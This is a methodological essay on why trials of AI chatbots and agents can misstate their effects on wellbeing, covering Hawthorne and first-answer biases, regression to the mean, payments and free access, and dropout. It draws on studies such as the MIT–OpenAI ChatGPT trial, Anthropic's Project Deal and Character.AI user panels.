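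Scholars believed the lighting data no longer existed, and nobody had formally analysed them until Levitt and List (2011) tracked them down. *Was there Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* reports that the remarkable patterns in existing accounts were "entirely fictional". Part of the problem was that the researchers changed the lights on Sundays, when the factory was closed, and measured output on Mondays (Wilson Quarterly, 2011). Workers were always more productive on Mondays, whether or not anyone was studying them.

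A little evidence for the effect survived the reanalysis. Output tended to be higher while experiments were under way, and it responded more to the researchers' changes in lighting than to natural ones. Levitt and List concluded that the evidence is "far more subtle than has been previously acknowledged", as quoted in *The Hawthorne Effect Revisited* (2009), a post on the economics blog Organizations and Markets. The factory experiments are therefore weak evidence for the effect, but other studies have looked for it since.

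### One name for several mechanisms

McCambridge and colleagues reviewed 19 studies designed to detect or measure a Hawthorne effect on behaviour, nearly all of them in health care. Twelve found at least some statistically significant effect. Pooling the 14 studies with yes-or-no outcomes gave an odds ratio of 1.17, with a confidence interval from 1.06 to 1.30. If half of the people outside a study would go for a screening test, that ratio implies that about 54% of those in the study would. The five randomised trials in the pool had a pooled odds ratio of only 1.06, with a confidence interval that included 1, the value for no effect.

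These averages combine very different results from treatments that ranged from posting a questionnaire to sitting in on a doctor's consultations. McCambridge and colleagues conclude that "there is no single Hawthorne effect" and that researchers who use the term should say what they mean by it. They left out studies of feelings, where they thought the effects might be larger, so their review doesn't supply a figure to subtract from the result of a wellbeing trial, but it does help to separate the mechanisms.

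Knowing that someone is watching can change behaviour directly. In one of the reviewed studies, staff in intensive care units used antiseptic hand rub on 45% of the occasions that called for it when they knew a nurse was recording them. They had used it on 29% of such occasions ten months earlier, when the same nurse watched covertly. The effect can wear off. In another study, patients' ratings of their clinic doctors rose by 13% when researchers sat in, then returned to the old level within 10 to 15 consultations. In an AI trial, being watched could easily make the product look worse, because people may confide less in a companion app if they know researchers will read the conversations.

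Attention from the research team can itself benefit participants. A weekly call from a research assistant provides company, which may help a lonely participant more than the app does. There is little evidence for the effect of attention alone. In a small dental study, 20 adolescents enrolled in the experimental arm of a trial had an average plaque score of 54 after three months, compared with 78 for 20 who received usual care. That difference is large, but it includes a placebo effect as well as any effect of attention.

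Questions can also make people think about something they had been ignoring. Of 123 men who completed a questionnaire related to prostate cancer testing, 11 later had the test, compared with 2 of 126 who had not completed one. In Sweden, 95% of people interviewed before an election voted, compared with 93% of those interviewed afterwards. A participant who reports every week how often she lacks companionship might phone her sister or brood. This mechanism differs from a demand effect because neither response requires her to guess what the researchers want.

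### First answers run high

People tend to report more distress the first time they complete a questionnaire than they do later. In *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports*, Shrout, Stadler and colleagues (2018) argue that the first answers are too high, whereas researchers had for decades often assumed that the later ones were too low. In four experiments, they randomly assigned when people started answering. One experiment followed law graduates, most of whom kept a diary from five weeks before their bar exam until a week after it, while a few gave their first answers on the final day. The regular diarists had relaxed by then, but that day the newcomers reported morning anxiety 0.84 SD higher. Only 23 graduates were in the late group, and the typical gap across the other measures and experiments was much smaller.

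Anvari, Efendic and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Self-Reports*, repeated the test on Prolific with 5,285 people in three studies. Those answering for the first time reported 0.33 SD more anxiety than those who had answered the same questions a day earlier. When the questionnaires covered symptoms over the past two weeks and were completed two weeks apart, the gap was 0.12 SD for anxiety and 0.13 SD for depression. Positive feelings differed less, by 0.13 SD on one scale and a statistically insignificant 0.04 SD on another. However, Arslan and colleagues found no effect in a diary study of more than 1,200 women, although some of the women first saw the relevant questions several days into the study.

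Nobody has established why reported anxiety falls after the first survey. People might calm down once they know what a study involves. To test this, Anvari and colleagues had one group first complete a survey without the anxiety questions. When this group and a group new to the study then answered those questions for the first time, they reported about the same anxiety. Familiarity with the particular questions seems to matter more than any real change in mood.

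In a randomised trial the two arms answer at the same time, so most of this bias cancels out. A before-and-after study is subject to all of it, so anxiety would appear to fall as much among people who had just given up a chatbot as among people who had started using one.

### Regression to the mean

Loneliness can also fall after recruitment through regression to the mean, as people who signed up in a bad week return to their usual level.

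Suppose that loneliness in a town averages 40 points with an SD of 10, and that scores taken a month apart correlate at 0.8. Researchers recruit people who average 55. If nobody does anything for them and the town's average stays the same, their expected average a month later is

40 + 0.8 × (55 − 40) = 52

Their scores have fallen by 3 points, or 0.30 SD, an apparent improvement nearly as large as the Flourish students' lead in pleasant feelings. This is not a Hawthorne effect, because the same fall would occur if the researchers had taken both scores from an archive and never contacted anybody. Regression to the mean also differs from the bias in first answers. That bias raises reports of distress across the whole sample, while regression depends on where people start, so a group recruited at 25 points would be expected to rise to 28.

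Researchers can avoid much of the problem by selecting people with one survey and taking the baseline from a second survey some weeks later. By then, many of those who were selected during a bad week will have recovered, and participants' inflated first answers will not count towards the baseline. During the delay, however, some volunteers will lose interest and others will stop being lonely enough to qualify.

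### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a trial in which every arm used a chatbot and was heavily surveyed. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, enrolled 2,539 US adults and analysed the 981 who completed the study. The nine arms combined three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics and a free choice). Participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They received a daily email, rated their mood before and after each conversation, completed a longer survey every week, and had agreed to let the researchers analyse their chats. Those who completed everything earned $100.

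Over the month, loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly, each with a coefficient of −0.02. Loneliness was scored from 1 to 4 with an SD of 0.77, so it fell by about 0.03 SD, or 0.10 SD if the coefficient is weekly. The trial had no arm that received the emails, mood ratings and loneliness questions without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that holidays or the season might explain both changes.

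If the bias in first answers were as large here as in Anvari and colleagues' two-week symptom questionnaires, it would be enough to produce the whole fall in loneliness, though they did not test a loneliness scale. Regression to the mean is a weaker explanation for the average fall, because the researchers did not select people for being lonely and the starting average was a moderate 2.22. It probably does explain why participants who began one point lonelier than others finished only 0.88 points lonelier, since we would expect this narrowing even without treatment.

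Comparisons between the arms are safer, since they all had the same surveys and reminders. After adjusting for time spent chatting, people with the voice versions finished 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people with text. Those assigned personal topics finished 0.03 points lonelier than those who could choose their topics freely. The adjustment weakens these comparisons somewhat, because the arm affected how long people chatted, which was 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Fang and colleagues also found that heavier users ended up lonelier, but participants chose how long to chat beyond the required five minutes, so the randomisation doesn't support the claim that longer use caused the loneliness.

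### Fifteen minutes of gratitude

A much shorter experiment, *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026), has the same gap. In it, 401 people spent at least 15 minutes writing about what they were grateful for, either in a letter to somebody or in a private reflection. An AI called Ami asked questions in some conditions and suggested wording in others. Participants answered wellbeing questions just before and just after writing. Life satisfaction, gratitude and positive feelings rose in all four conditions. Life satisfaction rose by about 0.8 to 2.2 points on a scale from 5 to 35.

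Bui and colleagues accept that they cannot credit the AI with these gains, because every condition included it. Gratitude writing is an obvious alternative explanation, since earlier experiments found that it improves mood without AI. The bias in first answers explains the results less well, because it should have made negative feelings fall at the second survey, but they rose. Writing about people one loves may cause sadness as well as gratitude.

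A fifth condition with the same writing task but without Ami would have settled much of this at little expense. Something like it arose by accident, as 16% of participants who gave written feedback on the question-asking version reported that the assistant was unavailable, showed errors or never appeared. But these participants were not chosen at random, so their scores could not replace a control arm.

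### Remedies and what they cost

The most common remedy is equal contact, in which every arm gets the same surveys, reminders and conversations with staff. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, people in both arms answered four surveys, gave two recorded interviews and spent at least ten minutes a day on their task. Equal contact makes control participants cost about as much as everyone else, which in this study was $110 each in base pay.

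Equal contact can also hide a real benefit. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, describe a trial of posters and pamphlets promoting flu vaccination. Uptake rose in both arms while public health data indicated a decrease, and the researchers wondered whether the trial itself had caused the rise. If it had, the posters and pamphlets may have had little room to raise uptake further. In the same way, if a weekly call from the research team relieves loneliness in both arms, a chatbot may show no benefit in the trial even if it would help people who receive no calls.

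Passive logs of behaviour don't prompt participants to reflect, and they avoid the problem of inflated first answers. They do less to reduce the feeling of being watched, because researchers normally need consent before recording. A settling-in period might help if participants get used to logging as the clinic doctors got used to visitors. Researchers can instead ask for existing logs after the trial ends, but many participants may refuse.

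Researchers can also give a randomly chosen part of each arm only the final survey. Comparing the arms within this group shows the chatbot's effect on people who have not already been questioned, which is closer to ordinary use. The main drawback is lower precision. If baseline and final scores correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the baseline removes 64% of the variation in final scores. Without a baseline, researchers would then need nearly three times as many people for an equally precise estimate. They also cannot check whether the people who dropped out of one arm were lonelier to begin with.

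The Solomon four-group design, which dates from 1949, combines people who have a baseline survey with people who do not. Chance decides who gets the treatment and, separately, who answers the baseline. A trial with weekly surveys would have to withhold those from the second group too. On a loneliness scale from 0 to 10, the final averages might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Surveys | Chatbot | Control | Difference |
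|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, weekly and final | 4.6 | 5.0 | −0.4 |
| Final only | 5.3 | 5.4 | −0.1 |

In the control arm, where nobody had a chatbot, people who had answered the earlier surveys finished 0.4 points less lonely than people answering for the first time. The surveys may have helped them, or the first-time respondents may have overstated their loneliness. The design cannot separate these explanations, but it does show that the chatbot reduced loneliness by 0.4 points among people surveyed regularly and by only 0.1 among people who were not. Perhaps the weekly questions reminded participants to use it. Customers who download the chatbot without the questionnaires should expect the smaller benefit.

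Estimating the gap between those two effects takes about four times as many people as estimating the chatbot's average effect with the same precision. With 1,000 people split equally among the four groups, chance alone could move the estimated gap by about 0.25 SD in either direction. A team with a few hundred participants would usually do better to ask fewer questions and include a group without the chatbot.

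## Free money, gifts and free access

Trials of AI systems usually pay their participants, and many also provide the product for free. Neutral wording and equal contact don't remove the resulting free-money effect, because it can occur even in participants who don't know what the study is testing and never hear from the research team between surveys.

### How money changes the results

Extra income can improve someone's life, for instance by letting them pay an overdue phone bill. The size of this effect depends on how short of money the person is and whether the money has arrived by the time they answer the survey.

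Gratitude mostly changes what participants report. Like politeness, it can do this even when they haven't guessed the study's aim. It probably raises ratings of the product more than answers about sleep or loneliness, which have little to do with the giver.

People also spend windfalls more readily than wages. Gamblers often bet more freely with their winnings than with the money they brought to the casino, which economists call the house-money effect. A participant with $100 of free credit may let a shopping agent buy things she would never pay for herself, and may not mind when it overpays. Her ratings then reflect what it is like to use the agent when its mistakes don't cost her any money.

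Paying participants to comply gives them a reason to open an app on days when they otherwise wouldn't. In Fang and colleagues' ChatGPT trial, participants had to chat every day to earn their full $100. Such payment makes an app look better than it would be for customers if the app helps only people who persist, and worse if the app becomes tiresome, because customers can stop using it.

Free access works like a gift of the purchase price. If a trial supplies a $20-a-month app for free, participants get the same benefit from the app as paying customers but have $20 more each month for everything else. They also never have to decide whether to renew, so people who would have cancelled stay in the results.

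### Equal and unequal payments

As with demand, money biases the comparison between two arms only if it affects them differently. If both arms receive the same fee on the same terms, its effect cancels out, provided that money affects people with and without the AI equally. The fee still influences who volunteers. If only the treatment arm receives money, the reported difference includes the money's whole effect.

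It is not always clear what counts as equal payment. A payment of $50 is a wage if it takes two weeks of effort, but closer to a windfall if it takes a single survey. When one arm does more, researchers can match the total or the rate, but not both. Zhao and colleagues offered bonuses for giving up AI of up to $80 for two weeks and $5.71 for one day, which is the same amount per day. A trial can also pay both arms the same sum at different times, so that only one arm has the money by the final survey.

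### Project Deal

Anthropic's marketplace experiment shows several of these influences at once. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employee volunteers for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. For a week, a Claude agent then traded on each person's behalf in the company's chat system, without consulting them about any deal. Each agent had $100 to spend. Afterwards, each participant received a gift card for $100, plus their agent's earnings and minus its spending.

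In the market where the deals counted, the agents agreed on 186 sales worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic describes the participants as "very enthusiastic". Most said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Employees in this market traded only with each other, so their spending and earnings cancelled out and the gift cards must have averaged $100. Anthropic therefore gave away about $6,900 to run a market with a turnover of about $4,000. The participants answered the survey before they received the gift cards or exchanged any goods, so spending the cards can't explain their enthusiasm. The prospect of a free $100 could explain some of it, as could goodwill towards Anthropic, which was both their employer and the maker of the product.

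The experiment also compared two models without participants' knowledge. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average, and Opus sold the same item for $3.64 more than Haiku did. A broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 with Opus selling and $38 with Haiku. Anthropic estimates that, across all four markets, Opus also paid $2.45 less than Haiku for the same item.

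The ratings hardly reflected any of this. Fairness scores were almost the same (4.05 and 4.06), and satisfaction was only 0.217 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale (p = 0.378). Participants also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had arranged, without knowing which set was real. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

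Everyone received the same $100 whichever model they got, so the money can't have caused the difference in prices, but it may have made people less sensitive to that difference. The 186 deals work out at about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases per person. If a stronger model gains about $2.68 on each sale (Anthropic's estimate from all four markets) and saves $2.45 on each purchase, it is worth roughly $14 per person. Someone expecting a free $100 may not mind losing $14, but might mind much more if the agent had been spending their wages.

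The satisfaction result is also imprecise. A difference of 0.217 with a p-value of 0.378 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.27 to 0.70, so people with Opus may have been noticeably more satisfied. The near-identical fairness scores are better evidence that participants didn't notice their disadvantage.

Project Deal was a pilot study of commerce. It measured deals, prices and opinions about them, not wellbeing, and no group traded without an agent. It therefore can't show that agents make people happier, or even that an agent works better than an ordinary noticeboard. But its comparison was randomised, and participants had equal money and did not know who had the weaker model, a combination few wellbeing trials achieve.

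### Project Swap

*Project Swap* (2026), Anthropic's sequel, changed both the incentive and the main measure. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. The reward was a summer read, and the company's summary mentions no cash budget. The new book was still a gift of sorts, but participants had to give one up to get it, so they gained much less to be grateful for.

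Participants also ranked ten books by their own interests, and Anthropic compared each ranking with the one made by the participant's agent. The two rankings put 61% of pairs of books in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is a rank correlation of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and attributes most of the market's shortcomings to what agents did not know about their owners.

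Grateful participants can easily inflate a satisfaction rating, but they would find it much harder to inflate their agreement with a ranking they haven't seen. Agreement is therefore well protected against gratitude and politeness, but it measures only how well the agent understood someone's taste. A person can receive the book they ranked first and never open it. To find out whether the swap improved anyone's summer, researchers would have to ask about the book and the summer some weeks later.

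Anthropic also re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model made more difference to the negotiations than the instructions did. The re-runs did not involve paying or questioning anybody again, so goodwill could not affect that comparison.

### What money does on its own

Trials that give people money without any AI show how much money alone can improve wellbeing. In *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) report that payments of €1,200 a month for three years in the German basic income trial raised an index of mental health, purpose in life and life satisfaction by 0.38 SD. The recipients were aged 21 to 40 and lived alone on below-average incomes, which the payments raised by 46% to 110%.

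The gains lasted after the money stopped. The index was still 0.33 SD higher than in the control arm six months after the final payment, and 0.36 SD higher after eighteen months. By contrast, the gain in satisfaction with income shrank from 0.68 SD after six months of payments to 0.35 SD at the end of the three years and a statistically insignificant 0.13 SD eighteen months later. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that recipients got used to the income but kept the changes it had allowed them to make. During the payments, recipients saved more than a third of the money and spent 1.3 hours more per week with friends than the control arm did.

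Gratitude is a poor explanation for this pattern, because it should have faded along with satisfaction with income. Compliance payments don't explain the lasting gain either, because both arms received the same €20 for each survey after the programme ended. During the three years of the programme, control participants could earn only €90 for surveys, while the treatment group received €43,200 in transfers.

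Disappointment in the control arm is harder to dismiss. More than two million people had registered for the trial, and those in the control arm knew they had come close to receiving the money. Their index fell by 0.07 SD from its starting level. If it would have stayed level without the disappointment, the money itself still raised recipients' index by about 0.30 SD. An AI trial in which the control arm knows others are getting $100 could have the same problem on a smaller scale.

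Other trials of regular payments have found smaller effects. Bohmann and colleagues discuss an American trial that paid $1,000 a month for three years and ruled out improvements in mental health larger than 0.028 SD. Its participants lived in households of three on average, so each person may have had less money to use as they liked. Among Swedish lottery winners, each $100,000 won raised long-term life satisfaction by 0.034 SD. If the effect were proportional to the amount, a $100 study payment would add about 0.00003 SD, though this estimate doesn't measure how someone feels on the day the money arrives.

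One-off payments can make people report feeling worse. *How Effective Is (More) Money?* (Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 5,243 Americans in poverty were randomly assigned to receive nothing, $500 or $2,000 during the pandemic. For the typical participant, $2,000 was about two months' household income. In all three surveys, held one, six and fifteen weeks later, both groups given cash reported significantly worse finances, psychological wellbeing and health than the control group, although social scientists and policymakers had predicted gains on every index. The people given $2,000 did no better than those given $500.

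Bank records showed that participants had spent the money, apparently mostly on bills and other necessities. The negative effects appeared mainly when people evaluated their lives, and less when they reported amounts or counted days. Jaroszewicz and colleagues think the cash drew attention to needs it could not meet. Someone deciding how to spend $500 has to open all their bills, and may discover that they total $3,000. Recipients did report thinking more about money and needing more of it for a wider range of expenses. In the researchers' economic model, people feel worse at first but benefit in the long run because they dealt with their debts earlier, and a large enough windfall can prevent the initial distress.

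The apparent harm from cash could have other explanations. Recipients might understate their wellbeing if they think needier people will get more help, but Jaroszewicz and colleagues tested for such strategic answers and consider them unlikely. More people also dropped out of the control arm, where 80% answered at least one later survey, compared with 90% of the $500 group and 88% of the $2,000 group. If the missing control participants were doing especially badly, the harm would look larger than it was. The researchers' checks suggest that dropout could have exaggerated the harm but is very unlikely to have hidden a meaningful benefit.

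How people spend a windfall may matter as well. *How spending decisions shape happiness in everyday life*, by Stenlund, Guo and colleagues, reports on 200 people in seven countries who each received $10,000 to spend within three months. After three months, their wellbeing had risen by 0.44 points more, on a standardised scale, than that of 100 people who received nothing. The 20% who enjoyed their purchases most gained 0.47 points more than the 20% who enjoyed them least. Stenlund and colleagues conclude that spending choices mattered about as much as getting the money. The data don't quite support this, because purchases were not randomly assigned, and people whose lives were improving anyway may have enjoyed everything more.

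Gratitude is a particular concern in that study because the money came from TED, the conference organisation, and its head greeted the recipients by video. Recipients also kept monthly spending diaries, which the control group did not. The 0.44 points may therefore include effects of gratitude and of keeping the diaries, as well as of the money.

None of these trials gives a figure that researchers could subtract from the result of an AI trial. The payments were much larger than a typical study fee, and their effects ranged from a lasting benefit to apparent harm. Researchers who want to know how a $100 payment affected their own participants have to vary the amount between participants.

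### Why 0.8 is the wrong answer

Suppose researchers want to know whether a shopping agent improves life satisfaction, measured from 0 to 10. Chance decides who gets the agent and, separately, who gets $100. The final averages, which are invented, look like this:

| | No cash | $100 |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Agent | 6.1 | 6.8 |

A company that gave one group the agent and $100, and the other group nothing, would see only the 6.8 and the 6.0. It might then announce that its agent raises life satisfaction by 0.8 points. But people who received $100 and no agent were already 0.5 points ahead, so most of the announced gain has nothing to do with the agent:

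0.8 = 0.5 (cash alone) + 0.1 (agent alone) + 0.2 (extra gain from having both)

The agent raises the average by 0.1 among people without the cash and by 0.3 among people with it. The larger gain is plausible because an agent can do little more than look for a bicycle, for example, unless it has the money to buy one. Customers who will spend their own money and get no gift should expect a gain closer to 0.1, but 0.3 is the better estimate if the company plans to give every new customer $100 of credit. Many papers would report the average of the two, 0.2, as the effect of the agent, but that figure describes a population in which half the users receive $100.

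Money can also make a useful agent look slightly harmful. If the participants resembled those of Jaroszewicz and colleagues, the cash might lower the average by 0.3 while the agent raised it by 0.2. People who had both would then average 0.1 lower than people who had neither.

The four-group design needs a large sample. With 1,000 people split equally and an SD of 2 points, the average effect of the agent has a margin of error of about 0.25 points. That is small enough to detect the average effect of the cash (0.6) but not that of the agent (0.2). The margin for the extra gain from having both the cash and the agent is about 0.5 points. A trial would need roughly 3,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting an average agent effect of 0.2, and giving half of them $100 would cost $155,000.

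### Cash-only arms

A cheaper design has two groups, one given $100 and the other given $100 plus the agent. In the example, the difference between them would be 0.3. This removes the effect of the cash from the comparison, but it can't show how the agent would perform for people who received no money.

The cash has to be the same for both groups in every respect that might affect mood or ratings, including the day it arrives, who gives it, the message that comes with it and how easy it is to spend. If one group gets a bank transfer and the other gets credit that only the agent can use, the second group has a less useful gift and more reason to treat it as play money. Even with identical payments, people in the cash-only group may feel they have missed the interesting part of the study if they know that others got an agent.

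Project Deal gave employees $100, an agent to haggle for them, a chance to clear out their cupboards and a party where they exchanged the goods. Comparing them with a group given only cash would not have separated the agent's effect from the effects of the clear-out and the party. Comparing them with a group that had everything except the agent, and haggled for itself in the same market, would have isolated what the agent added, including any time and awkwardness it saved.

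Researchers can also pay people after the last survey, so that the money can't improve their lives during the study. Jaroszewicz and colleagues did this with a separate $1,000 prize draw that their recruitment email advertised. People can still feel grateful or look forward to the money, as Project Deal illustrates, and those who need money soon may not be willing to wait.

### Asking what people would pay

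In Project Deal, 46% of participants said they would pay for an agent, but the question had no reported price. Someone willing to pay 50 cents and someone willing to pay $50 could both truthfully say yes. Participants also didn't have to spend any money to say yes, and people often say they would buy things that they later don't buy. If the figure means 24 of the 52 people who finished the survey, then only 35% of all 69 participants said yes.

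When an offer is real, a participant who answers carelessly may overpay or miss a purchase she wanted. In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, used by economists, each participant states the highest price she would pay, for example for another month with the agent. A computer then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than her stated price, she buys the month at the drawn price. If it is higher, she can't buy.

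The best strategy is to be honest. Suppose the month is worth $8 to her. If she says $12 and the computer draws $11, she has to pay $3 more than it is worth to her. If she says $5 and the computer draws $6, she misses a purchase that would have left her $2 better off. Saying $8 avoids both mistakes. The rules confuse some people, so researchers may prefer to randomly assign each participant a price of $5, $10 or $20 for the agent and count how many buy at each price.

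The house-money effect can undermine either method. If participants pay out of the $100 that the study has just given them, a $10 subscription may seem cheap. To reduce this effect, researchers can ask participants to pay with their own bank cards, or they can hand out the study fee several weeks before making the offer. They can also measure the effect by randomly assigning participants to receive the fee before or after the offer. If the first group would pay $9 on average and the second $6, having the money in hand accounts for $3 of the $9.

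In a deactivation trial, researchers instead ask participants how much they would have to be paid to give up an AI assistant for a month. The random draw works in the same way, except that it sets a payment to the participant. People tend to demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, so this question usually makes a product look more valuable. A company could quote the payment users would accept to give up its assistant, while a critic quotes what the same users would pay to get it, and both figures could be accurate.

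Willingness to pay does not measure wellbeing. A rich person can offer more than a poor one for the same relief from loneliness. People may also pay for something that does not improve their lives. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the more eager AI was more engaging but did not improve emotional health over a month. Someone dependent on a companion app might pay more for it than anyone else and be worse off for having it.

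## Self-selection and dropout

Payment also influences who takes part in a trial. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users for their deactivation trial and found 2,895 who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Of everyone screened, 1,250 met all the criteria and received an invitation, and 625 took part. People who would have wanted $200 a week are missing from the results, although giving up AI might affect them the most.

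Self-selection can happen at four points, and the consequences for a randomised trial differ:

| Decision | Who is missing | Consequence in a randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteering | People who never sign up | The comparison is fair but may not hold for other people |
| Using the product | People who sign up and then ignore it | No bias if researchers analyse everyone by assigned arm |
| Staying in the study | People who stop answering | Can bias the comparison between the arms |
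| Answering the satisfaction survey | People who have no opinion to give, or have left | Can bias the ratings |

People volunteer for a trial before being randomly assigned to an arm, so both arms contain a similar mix of volunteers. A large sample does not make those volunteers typical. Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview conducted by Claude, and 80,508 people took part within a week. In its economic analysis of the answers, Anthropic gave people's productivity gains an average rating of 5.1 on a seven-point scale where 2 meant no change. It cautioned that active users who are willing to take a survey may report more benefit than the average user.

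Satisfaction surveys are especially vulnerable because there is usually no control arm to compare the ratings with. Suppose 1,000 people download an app, and the 300 who are still using it a month later rate it 8.5 out of 10. If the other 700 would have given it 5, the average customer's rating is about 6. (Project Deal had a small version of this problem, since its participants were staff volunteers and not all of them finished the survey.)

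In an observational study, where nobody assigns people to arms at random, selection at any of these points can distort the result.

### Six months with Claude

Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026, and 624 of them responded again in September. They were paying, active users, according to a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026). Anthropic asked about life satisfaction, relationships, how capable people felt and how well they knew their own minds, and compared the answers with usage records. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) reports as its main finding that wellbeing was more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude.

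The best predictor was intentionality, meaning whether people use AI deliberately and feel in control of it. 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary, gives its correlations with self-knowledge (0.36), relationships (0.29), capability (0.21) and life satisfaction (0.17). Squaring these figures shows that intentionality statistically accounts for 13% of the variation in self-knowledge and 3% in life satisfaction. Time on Claude.ai, active days and number of conversations had almost no relationship with any of the four measures. Even the heaviest 1% and 5% of users did not have noticeably lower wellbeing, though these groups were small.

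These links don't show that deliberate use makes people happier. Anthropic suggests that people who know what they want may find it easier to decide when to use AI, and that people who feel disconnected may open a chatbot when they could have asked a friend. Some people also rate themselves highly on everything, and when the researchers allowed for this, the links with capability and life satisfaction weakened, while the other two remained fairly clear. The strongest link, between intentionality and self-knowledge, may be partly due to similar questions. The intentionality questions included whether using AI was a considered choice, and the self-knowledge questions included whether people relied on their own judgement when making decisions.

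The lack of a link between heavy use and low wellbeing is just as hard to interpret. People whose heavy use had gone badly might have cancelled their subscriptions before March, and the survey would then have missed them. It would also have missed people who used Claude to get through a difficult month and then stopped, so some evidence of benefit could be missing. Income could create a link between use and wellbeing. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, were slightly more satisfied with life if they used it more, but people with higher incomes may be both more satisfied and better able to afford heavy use.

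Between March and September, the average capability score fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, the only significant change among the four measures. Among 18- to 24-year-olds it fell by 0.27. Both averages come from the same 624 people, so the score can't have fallen merely because more confident users left the sample. But 1,568 people did not answer the second survey. If their scores rose by an average of 0.04 points, the average for the original group did not fall.

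Anthropic says it cannot tell whether AI caused the decline, because it did not test anyone's skills and had no comparison group of people who did not use Claude. It also notes that many young people start a course or a job in September. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the company wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales, which one outside researcher thought would have been fairly easy to use.

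### A year with Character.AI

People who use AI for company often differ from other users before they start. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to say they used it mainly for companionship, and those who gave this reason reported lower wellbeing. Yet people who used the chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing. A critic and the company could each cite one of these results, but neither shows how the chatbots affected users' wellbeing.

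Following people over time should help, because researchers can account for their initial wellbeing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then 439 of them again about a year later. How intensively people used chatbots at baseline did not directly predict their later wellbeing after adjusting for initial wellbeing and later use. However, intensive users tended to remain so, and people who were still using chatbots heavily had slightly lower wellbeing. Through this route, each additional SD of baseline intensity went with wellbeing about 0.03 SD lower a year later.

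People who used chatbots more at follow-up also spent less time with others in person, which the researchers think may explain their lower wellbeing. But the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, alongside chatbot use and wellbeing, so they can't tell whether chatbots replaced time with friends or people turned to chatbots after losing touch with friends.

Only 37.1% of the original participants returned. The researchers could not contact 59.5% of the baseline group because they were no longer active on Prolific, the website that had recruited them. Of the remaining 478 or so people, 439 (92%) answered. Whether someone returned therefore depended mainly on whether they were still doing paid online surveys.

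People who keep doing paid surveys for a year differ from those who drop out. Each additional standard deviation (SD) of baseline wellbeing reduced the odds of returning by about 27%, and each additional SD of intensity of chatbot use reduced them by about 37%. Single people were more likely to return. The final panel therefore had a larger share of unhappy people and a smaller share of intensive users than the group that started.

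The researchers tried to deal with this by using the economist James Heckman's selection correction. First, a model predicts each person's chance of returning from their baseline answers and their record on Prolific. The wellbeing analysis then includes an extra term for each person who did return, called the inverse Mills ratio:

λ = φ(s) ÷ Φ(s)

s is the person's score in the return model, Φ(s) is their predicted chance of returning, and φ(s) is the height of the normal curve at s. λ is about 0.3 for someone with an 84% chance of returning and 1.5 for someone with a 16% chance. A person who returned despite a low predicted chance probably had an unrecorded reason, such as losing a job and having more time for surveys. If such reasons also affect wellbeing, the extra term should account for that effect.

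The correction assumes that the unrecorded influences on returning and on wellbeing follow a joint normal distribution. To be convincing, it also needs a variable that affects whether people return but has no other connection with their later wellbeing. The main candidate here is the number of tasks a person had already completed successfully on Prolific. An additional SD was associated with double the odds of returning. But someone who has done thousands of online tasks may be out of work or stuck at home, which could lower their wellbeing and give them more time for chatbots. In that case, the correction could make the estimate worse.

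Zhang and colleagues accept that it cannot remove bias from unobserved factors, which could go in either direction. Suppose 200 intensive users took part, and over the year 100 gained a point of wellbeing and 100 lost one, so the true average change is zero. If 30 of those who gained and 50 of those who lost come back, perhaps because happier people found better jobs and left Prolific, the average change among returners is −0.25. If instead the unhappiest people stop answering surveys, and 50 of those who gained and 30 of those who lost come back, it is +0.25.

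Even a perfect correction for dropout would not explain why some people used chatbots more than others. It would also leave out people who tried Character.AI briefly and gave up, because only those who had used it for more than a month could join.

### "Those who used it more improved more"

A dose-response pattern, in which the people who used a product most improved most, is good evidence that the product works when the researcher sets the dose, as in a laboratory. Companies often present this pattern as evidence, but in most trials of AI products participants choose their own dose, which makes the evidence weaker.

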